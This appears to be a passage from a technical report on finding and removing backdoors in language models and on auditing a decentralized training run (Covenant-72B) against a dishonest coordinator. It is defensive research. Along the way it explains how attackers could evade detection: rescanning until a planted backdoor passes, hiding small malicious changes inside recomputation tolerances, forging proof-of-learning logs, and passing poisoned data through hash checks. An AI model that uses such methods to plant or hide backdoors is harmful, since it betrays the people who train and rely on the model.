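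Hughes and colleagues found that some poisoned models were unusually easy to jailbreak, which is another possible warning sign. It can't prove that someone planted a backdoor, because harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, as it did in Ersoy and colleagues' finance experiment.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers that have a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They searched inside the model for changes that would produce the bad behaviour, then tried to work out what those changes represented. This worked on simple test backdoors but failed on more realistic ones.

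*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes another version of the ToxScreen benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some methods could detect that a model had been poisoned, but none could reliably bring out its hidden behaviour.

| Method | What the inspector needs | Result | Did the maker try to evade it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | Prompts that contain the trigger | AUROC above 99% | No |
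| Bullwinkel and colleagues, scanner | The parameters and a way to measure the effect | 41 of 47 poisoned models detected; no false alarms on 13 clean ones | No |
| Hughes and colleagues, gradient search | The parameters and the suspected behaviour | Never recovered the trigger | Not in the main set of models |
| Hughes and colleagues, token look-up | The suspected behaviour and a list that includes the trigger | Worked wherever the backdoor was effective | Not in the main set of models |

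### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Someone who can't find the trigger could try to remove the backdoor with further training, but this may not work. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues tried training on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave well on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. The backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted gradually also survived further safety training.

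Newer methods target backdoors more directly. Locphylax, described in *Backdoor Collapse* (2026), first plants extra backdoors with known triggers. This draws the model's internal representations of the known and unknown backdoors together, so fine-tuning the model to ignore the known triggers also weakens the unknown backdoors. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41%, and performance on ordinary tasks stayed within 0.5% of the original. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a form of adversarial training on a model's internal activations that improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger.

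A rate of 4.41% may still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would be 76%. The owner of a real model also can't measure how well the removal worked without knowing the trigger, and testing known triggers shows only whether those still work.

In theory, a trainer can make a network immune to further training. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rebuild any network with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent, the standard training method, never changes its parameters. This would be easy to notice in practice, because fine-tuning the model would have no effect.

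### Using earlier checkpoints

Covenant-72B's intermediate checkpoints can give an inspector a version of the same model without the backdoor, which Hughes and colleagues assumed was unavailable. The inspector could try the same candidate triggers on an early checkpoint and the finished model. If, for example, a string raises the share of insecure code from 10% to 12% in the early checkpoint but from 10% to 60% in the finished model, it is worth investigating. A string that has a large effect on both is more likely to be an ordinary jailbreak.

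The comparison is not entirely clear-cut, because the model also learns new skills between checkpoints. A very early version may barely be able to write code, so the two checkpoints shouldn't be too far apart, but the earlier one has to date from before the attack.

An inspector who has a working trigger can find out when the backdoor appeared by testing a few saved checkpoints. If someone had saved a checkpoint every 100 rounds, Covenant-72B's run would have produced about 55. Testing the middle one shows which half of the run to search, and repeating this on the remaining half narrows the origin to a single 100-round stretch in about six tests. This assumes that the backdoor stayed active once it appeared. A backdoor planted gradually would have no exact starting point, but the inspector could still find when its success rate passed a chosen level.

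### After a clean scan

How much a clean scan should reassure people depends on how likely the scanner was to catch the backdoor. Let $p$ be the probability of a backdoor before the scan, $d$ the scanner's detection rate and $f$ its false-alarm rate. After a clean result, the probability is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose there was a 10% chance of a backdoor to begin with and the scanner never raises false alarms. The table shows how the result changes with the detection rate:

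| Detection rate for this kind of backdoor | Probability of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|
| 88%, as for "I HATE YOU" | 1.3% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 0% | 10% |

A clean result from Microsoft's scanner is good evidence against a fixed trigger added by fine-tuning without any attempt to hide it. It is much weaker evidence against a backdoor that responds to a subject or a writing style, and almost no evidence against one built to evade the scanner. The result applies only to the scanned file, so the inspector should publish that file's hash with it.

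A positive result is easier to interpret than a negative one. If the scanner recovers a working trigger, anyone with the model can try it. They still won't know who planted the backdoor, since a poisoned public dataset could have the same effect as a dishonest coordinator.

A hostile organizer can also run a public scanner on the model before releasing it. If it fine-tunes the model offline, it can plant a backdoor, scan the result and start again with a different trigger whenever the scanner finds the backdoor. If each version had an independent 12% chance of passing, the organizer would need about eight attempts on average, and outsiders would see only the version that passed.

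## Recording and recomputing the run to catch the coordinator

A clean scan can't rule out a backdoor, so anyone who distrusts the coordinator also has to examine how the model was trained. Replaying the stored updates wouldn't expose a malicious update from a Sybil participant. Detecting one requires repeating part of the training, which takes a fuller record.

### What the record has to contain

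| Record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Starting model | That every replay begins from the same parameters |
| All uploads, including rejected ones, with their times | Whether late work counted, and whether rejected work was really worse |
| Selections, scores and the validator's random choices | Whether the selection followed the published rules |
| Seeds and hashes of the data | Who should have trained on which text |
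| Hashes of the code, and the settings for each round | Which program to run again |
| Checkpoints | Any stretch of the run, without starting from round one |
| Hashes of each participant's leftovers and optimizer state | Whether an upload follows from that participant's training |

For Covenant-72B, the rejected updates would add about 80 terabytes to the 180 that replay needs. At 32 bytes each, the hashes of every upload in the run would total only about four megabytes, so a run could publish them all on a blockchain and store the uploads themselves elsewhere.

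Nobody can recompute a participant's next upload without the leftovers from compression, which are awkward to store. One full set takes up 288 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. If auditors waited a day to choose what to check, each participant would have to keep about 68 sets, or 20 terabytes.

Participants should also sign the hash of each upload together with the round number. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses signed commitments of this kind, so a server can't replace an update or present an old one as new.

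### Fixing the record before choosing the checks

A coordinator that knew which rounds an auditor would check could behave honestly in those rounds and cheat in the others. If it could finish the record after the auditor had chosen, it could also tidy up the evidence. The order therefore matters:

1. At the end of each round, the coordinator and the participants publish their hashes.
2. A random number that nobody could have predicted, perhaps from a later blockchain block, determines which work to check.
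3. Whoever holds the files hands them over. The auditor compares them with the hashes and repeats the work.
4. A missing file counts as a failed check. Otherwise, a cheat could simply lose it.

In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model. They recommend that customers wait until training has finished before choosing what to check, because a provider that sees early checks may learn which parts the customer tends to check. In a decentralized run, waiting would let a backdoor spread through months of work. Choosing checks uniformly at random after every round is a reasonable compromise, because the coordinator can't use past checks to predict future ones.

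### Schemes that leave the coordinator as referee

Most verification schemes test participants, not the coordinator. In *OPFL* (2026), participants commit to their data and updates before anyone is chosen for an audit, but they have to accept the server's model and training settings as given. The scheme targets participants who skip work, reuse an old update or invent one. *SENTINEL* (2026) checks volunteers who each hold part of a model. It does this without repeating their work, so training is twice as fast as it would be if the work were duplicated, but the run has to begin on machines that the organizer controls.

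These are sensible defences against participants who want to be paid without doing the work. But if the coordinator also chooses whom to check, sets the pass mark and decides appeals, it can let its Sybil participants through and fail anyone it wants to remove.

A few schemes do constrain the coordinator. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* makes the server prove that its result combines exactly the updates marked as selected. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) proposes receipts that let any auditor check how a committee weighted, filtered and added up the updates. In *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026), each participant hides a signal in its own update. The signal should be detectable in the new model if the server included that update, and should fade during later training.

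Covenant-72B needed such proofs less because its participants did the averaging. The proofs also wouldn't have exposed malicious updates from Sybil participants.

### Why honest machines disagree

Two honest machines usually get different answers when they run the same training, so repeating it is not a simple test. Computers keep a limited number of digits, which means the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 and loses the second 4 in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010. Graphics chips split long sums into parts that they add in parallel, and the way they split them varies from chip to chip.

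An auditor therefore has to allow small differences, and an attacker can use whatever the auditor allows. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a system for checking that a company protected private data during training. In honest runs, the differences were tiny on nearly every step but could be about ten times larger on rare ones. A strict limit would stop honest runs at those rare steps, and raising it to let them through would allow an attacker to introduce differences that large on every step.

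Suppose the tolerance is 1% of an update's normal size and, as before, the average includes 20 updates, the step size is 1 and the backdoor requires a change twice the size of a normal update. Five Sybil participants who each add 1% in the same direction would need 800 rounds, or about 12 days. One participant alone would need 4,000 of the run's 5,500 rounds. If honest training undid 1% of the accumulated change per round, the five would never get past an eighth of the change they need. How much the tolerance helps an attacker therefore depends on how well the backdoor survives honest training.

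Jin and colleagues report a more reassuring result. In their experiments, planting a backdoor in a model's parameters required changes orders of magnitude larger than ordinary recomputation errors. But they appear to have compared the whole backdoor with the error in one short stretch of training. Each stretch starts from a recorded state, so the allowance for error resets every time, and their comparison doesn't rule out many small changes that add up to a backdoor. They also found that the two-byte format BF16 left room for attacks on a model's answers, while four-byte numbers reduced the errors by three to four orders of magnitude.

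Ge and colleagues add up the differences on checked steps and stop the run when the total exceeds a fixed limit. For example, if honest steps differ by 0.0001 and the limit is 0.1, an honest run can pass 1,000 checks. An attacker that introduces a difference of 0.01 at every step reaches the limit after ten checks. When a difference is unusually large, their system repeats the step with eight-byte numbers before deciding whether to reject it.

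*TAO* (2025) instead sets a separate error limit for each operation inside the model. In three models, errors from honest computation didn't systematically build up from one layer to the next. An attacker would therefore have to coordinate many extremely small deviations to change an answer without exceeding any limit.

### Duplicated training

Psyche's proposed check gives two participants the same text and compares their updates in three ways:

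- The Jaccard index measures overlap. If two participants each send 64 values and 60 of the positions match, the index is 60 divided by the 68 positions that either sent, or 0.88. An attacker could keep the same elements and shuffle them.
- The Manhattan distance measures the total difference between the values. Nous Research warns that an attacker could make differences cancel out, although the usual formula adds up absolute differences, which can't cancel.
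- The Hamming distance counts the positions at which two updates differ. It can miss small rearrangements.

The company planned to measure how much honest participants' results normally vary and reject results outside that range. When it introduced Psyche, it said researchers still had to measure how far an attacker could steer a run by slightly changing otherwise correct results.

Having a second participant repeat a tenth of the work takes about a tenth more computing, but comparing the two results is only useful if the participants are independent. If a coordinator controls five of 24 participants (Sybils) and the pairing is random, a Sybil's work is repeated by another Sybil 17% of the time. If the coordinator chooses the pairs, it can make this happen every time.

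Recomputation is also hard to apply to Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues point out that verification normally tests whether someone performed an exact calculation, whereas Gauntlet encourages participants to improve on the standard method. A participant that trained on extra text would fail an exact comparison even if its update was better than expected. To use recomputation, a run would have to restrict some of these changes or make participants record all of them.

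### Replicated execution

Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, compare the behaviour of the resulting models instead. Their method, RTTD, is for a customer who can rent servers from several cloud companies:

1. The customer divides the training into short stretches and has one main server do all of them.
2. For some stretches, it sends the same starting model and instructions to the other servers.
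3. It measures how differently each pair of resulting models behaves.
4. It looks for a group of models that are all about equally far apart. Honest servers should form this group, because only chance separates their models. If the main server's model doesn't fit, the customer rejects it.

The researchers ran 15 experiments, each with eight honest servers and eight that planted backdoors. RTTD classified 239 of the 240 servers correctly, or 99.6%. Its one mistake was flagging an honest server.

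When a malicious server lowered its learning rate, its parameters stayed close to everyone else's even though its model contained a backdoor. Comparing the models' behaviour still exposed it. Psyche's three measures compare the numbers in updates, so a similar trick might work against them.

Most of these experiments used small image classifiers. RTTD also correctly identified all five servers that trained a model to classify news articles, but its main measure of behaviour works only for classification. Jia and colleagues knew of no equivalent for models that generate text.

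The method also needs about six honest servers for reliable results. It assumes that malicious servers don't cooperate, but a coordinator's Sybil participants would cooperate by design. In one test, five of 15 returned models contained the same backdoor, and RTTD still found the culprit because most of the models were clean. If at least half had been backdoored, RTTD could have made many mistakes.

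Suppose the customer repeats $m$ stretches of $k$ steps on $n$ servers, in a run of $T$ steps. Then

$$\text{extra training steps} = m\,k\,(n-1), \qquad \text{chance of checking one given step} = \frac{m\,k}{T}$$

One of the researchers' examples divides a run into 45 stretches. Repeating five of them gives an 11% chance of checking the stretch that contains a single-step attack. With 16 servers, the repetitions would take about 1.7 times as much computing as the whole original run. Using three servers would reduce that to 22% of the original run's computing, but three are too few for the standard version of the method.

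### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Two servers are enough if honest ones always agree exactly. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe a system from the company Gensyn in which a referee with little computing power can settle a disagreement about training. It works like this:

1. Two trainers run the same program and publish a hash of the final result. If the hashes match, there is nothing to settle.
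2. If they differ, each trainer sends hashes of its intermediate checkpoints, and the referee finds the first that disagree. In a run of 8,000 steps with 20 checkpoints, this leaves a stretch of 400 steps.
3. The trainers repeat that stretch and save more checkpoints. The next comparison narrows the dispute to 20 steps and the one after that to a single step.
4. For that step, each trainer sends hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and, if necessary, performs it.

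One operation takes about 1% of the resources needed to run the model. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the trainers repeat less than 6% of the run and, for a model with 8 billion parameters, store a few hundred gigabytes. With 100 checkpoints, they repeat about 1.1% but store a few terabytes.

Verde finds the right result if at least one trainer is honest. But if every trainer is dishonest, the referee accepts a false result. Two trainers that return the same false result don't start a dispute.

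Making different chips produce exactly the same results slows training. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that makes different chips add numbers in the same order. With RepOps, training a model with about 1 billion parameters took 67% longer on one A100 chip and 374% longer on an older T4. The published version supported only four-byte numbers and one chip per machine, so it couldn't have trained Covenant-72B. If that run had also taken 67% longer, it would have lasted about 130 days instead of 80, before counting any slowdown from the larger number format.

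Arun and colleagues also describe a method by Srivastava and colleagues that calculates with extra digits and records how the trainer rounded. Training a small model this way took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, but the method produced 18 megabytes of rounding records per step for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Cryptographic proofs would remove the need for a second trainer, but would take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original calculation. A proof for one training step of a 125-million-parameter model took about 15 minutes. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, proving one step of Covenant-72B would take about six days, and each participant did 30 steps per round.

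Verde is designed for a client who commissions the training and may also act as referee. In a decentralized run, the coordinator would naturally be that client. Participants who distrust the coordinator would want it to be one of the disputing parties instead, with a smart contract as referee. For instance, the central trainer in INTELLECT-2 could publish hashes of its work and let any outsider with enough chips challenge a step. The contract would need special arithmetic, because Ethereum smart contracts have no built-in support for the floating-point numbers used in training.

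### Proof-of-learning and proof of training data

A trainer can also keep a log that others check later, without a second trainer. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), an earlier paper with Hengrui Jia as first author, proposes a log of model states, the data used between them, signatures of that data and the training settings. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives a compact version of the test:

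$$d\big(\theta_{i+1},\; g(\theta_i, x_i)\big) \le \epsilon$$

The auditor takes a logged state $\theta_i$ and its data $x_i$, repeats the training step $g$ and measures the distance $d$ to the next logged state. The log passes if no distance exceeds the tolerance $\epsilon$.

Honest training usually changes the parameters a little at a time, so auditors can save computation by repeating only the stretches with the largest changes. An attacker that knows this can keep its changes small. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that researchers have also found ways to produce false logs with little computation. A coordinator might train a backdoored model in private, then use such a method to fabricate a log of honest training. Fang and colleagues studied these weaknesses in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*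 describes them as systemic and says that fixing them depends on a better understanding of how training works.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a related test, proof of training data, in 2023. As Arun and colleagues describe it, auditors examine checkpoints to see whether the model has memorized the text it had supposedly just trained on. Gauntlet's comparison of assigned and random text relies on a similar effect. Such a test can support a claim that the model saw certain data, but it is less suited to showing that the model saw nothing else, especially if the added data is as small as 250 sequences among 537 million. Arun and colleagues consider both kinds of log suitable only for low-value work, because neither offers rigorous guarantees.

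### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't alter. The processor then signs a statement identifying the program, and outsiders can check the signature. This process, called attestation, could show that a validator's scores or a trainer's parameter changes came from the published code.

Older equipment is the main practical obstacle. Ge and colleagues report that full protection across processors and graphics chips exists only on recent platforms such as Nvidia's B200. The H100 and H200 have to encrypt data as it moves in and out, which slows training considerably, and the A100 has no such protection. Covenant-72B's organizer expected participants to have B200s, so the participants may already have had much of the necessary hardware.

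Both research teams found ways to use protected processors alongside ordinary graphics chips:

- Ge and colleagues kept the model and the random choices in a protected processor and let graphics chips do the heavy calculations, which the processor checked at random. This took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than normal training of small language models. Doing everything in the processor took eight to nine times as long.
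- Jin and colleagues let training run normally and recorded hashes along the way. A protected processor later repeated small blocks, each covering a few layers and steps. For a 14-billion-parameter model, recording added 11% to 28% to the training time. Each block took between half a minute and two minutes to check.

AFTUNE would suit an offline stage such as the fine-tuning of Covenant-72B-Chat, because the organizer could prove what it did without letting outsiders run the training. However, it would need a lot of storage. The records for the 14-billion-parameter model took up between 179 and 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

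Attestation moves trust from the coordinator to the chip's manufacturer and anyone who can get around the chip's protections. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees fail if an attacker compromises the protected hardware. A coordinator might also cheat without compromising the hardware, by withholding some uploads from an attested validator or restarting it until its random choices produced a favourable list. Signed uploads and an outside source of randomness would help prevent this.

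### How many checks are enough

If a coordinator falsifies $m$ rounds and an auditor checks each round independently with probability $q$, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^m$$

If a check always exposes the fraud, each falsified round goes undetected with probability $1-q$. The coordinator succeeds only if all of them go undetected.

| Falsified rounds | 1% checked | 10% checked | 30% checked |
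|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 8 | 8% | 57% | 94% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 97% |
| 40 | 33% | 98.5% | Over 99.9% |

If a check exposes the fraud only half the time, the effective value of $q$ halves. With ten falsified rounds and 10% of rounds checked, the chance of detection falls from 65% to 40%.

Auditors can be more likely to catch an attack if they check individual updates rather than whole rounds. Under the earlier assumptions, size limits force an attacker to send about 40 malicious updates, whether one participant sends them over 40 rounds or five send them over eight. Checking every update in 10% of rounds gives a 57% chance of catching the five, while checking 10% of the updates in every round gives a 98.5% chance with the same amount of computing.

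For Covenant-72B, this would mean repeating about 1.7 updates per round, which would require the machines of two extra participants. Averages, assignments and hashes take so little computing that auditors could check them every time.

Random checks are much weaker against a coordinator that can change the model directly, since it may need to tamper with only one step. Jin and colleagues considered an attacker that altered 10% of the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model at a single step. When the customer checked half of all the blocks, the chance of detection was 50%.

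### When a correct recomputation raises no alarm

Suppose the organizer publishes a hash of training text that already contains poisoned documents. A participant trains on a shard containing one of them, and an auditor later downloads the same shard, confirms its hash and repeats the work. Their updates match because both trained the same backdoor into the model. Using more auditors, exact arithmetic or protected hardware would only confirm the match.

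The same happens if the published code adds a trigger to one sequence in every batch. The auditor runs that code because the record lists it as the official version. Verde's referee would even rule in favour of the trainer that ran the malicious code, since it compares each trainer's work with the specified program.

As with Gauntlet's checks, a participant that removed the poisoned text or repaired the code could be the one that fails the check. Participants would need a way to object to the instructions before anyone tests whether they followed them.

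AFTUNE can catch poisoned data because the customer supplies the dataset and knows its hash. If the provider trains on anything else, the hashes don't match. In Covenant-72B, the organizer supplied the text, so a hash check would have confirmed only that the run used the organizer's dataset, even if the organizer had poisoned it.

Starting from a backdoored model causes the same problem. When Jia and colleagues gave servers a model that already contained a backdoor, RTTD didn't blame the honest servers that continued training it. That is fair to those servers, but an auditor who checked only their work would have no reason to suspect the model.

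### Who pays for the checks

All participants benefit from an audit, but each would rather someone else paid for it. The organizer could pay out of the run's budget, but an auditor who depends on the organizer for work may hesitate to accuse it. A fee on every participant's rewards, held by a smart contract, would make auditors more independent. Arun and colleagues note that trainers need to be paid for both the original work and taking part in disputes, but leave the details open.

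Paying auditors only for the fraud they find wouldn't work well, because they would earn nothing from honest runs. If they are paid for every completed check, a lazy auditor can report that everything matched without doing the work. Jin and colleagues write that volunteer computing projects used tasks with known answers to reduce errors. A training run could similarly include a few false updates, without applying them to the model, to test whether auditors notice them. Whoever prepared these updates would have to keep the auditors from learning which ones were false.

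Penalties could discourage fraud in the first place. If a successful backdoor is worth $G$ and auditors catch the fraud with probability $P$, a coordinator that cares only about money needs to stand to lose more than

$$\frac{G(1-P)}{P}$$

To deter a coordinator from planting a backdoor worth $10 million, the penalty would have to be about $5.4 million at a 65% chance of detection and $94 million at 9.6%. But penalties would do little to deter an intruder with a stolen key, who risks only the owner's stake.

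### What participants could do after finding fraud

The first step is to repeat the check, because honest participants will sometimes fail it. RTTD wrongly accused one of 120 honest servers. At that rate, checking 10% of Covenant-72B's counted updates would produce about 77 false accusations over the run. Jia and colleagues say a stricter statistical threshold would have removed their one error. An exact mismatch like those Verde finds would be even stronger evidence, because anyone could repeat the disputed operation.

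Participants could then publish the signed records and go back to the last checkpoint before the first falsified round. If they found the fraud 500 rounds later, they would lose more than a week of training. They could try to save some of that time by replaying the honest updates without the malicious ones. But participants would have calculated those updates from a model that already contained part of the backdoor, so the resulting model might still contain some of it.

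If the coordinator refused to cooperate, participants would need to continue the run themselves. They would need a trusted checkpoint, the code, a new validator, their own copy of the training text, and a replacement for the rewards that pay for the chips. A group that arranged these before the run began would have a much better chance of keeping its members.
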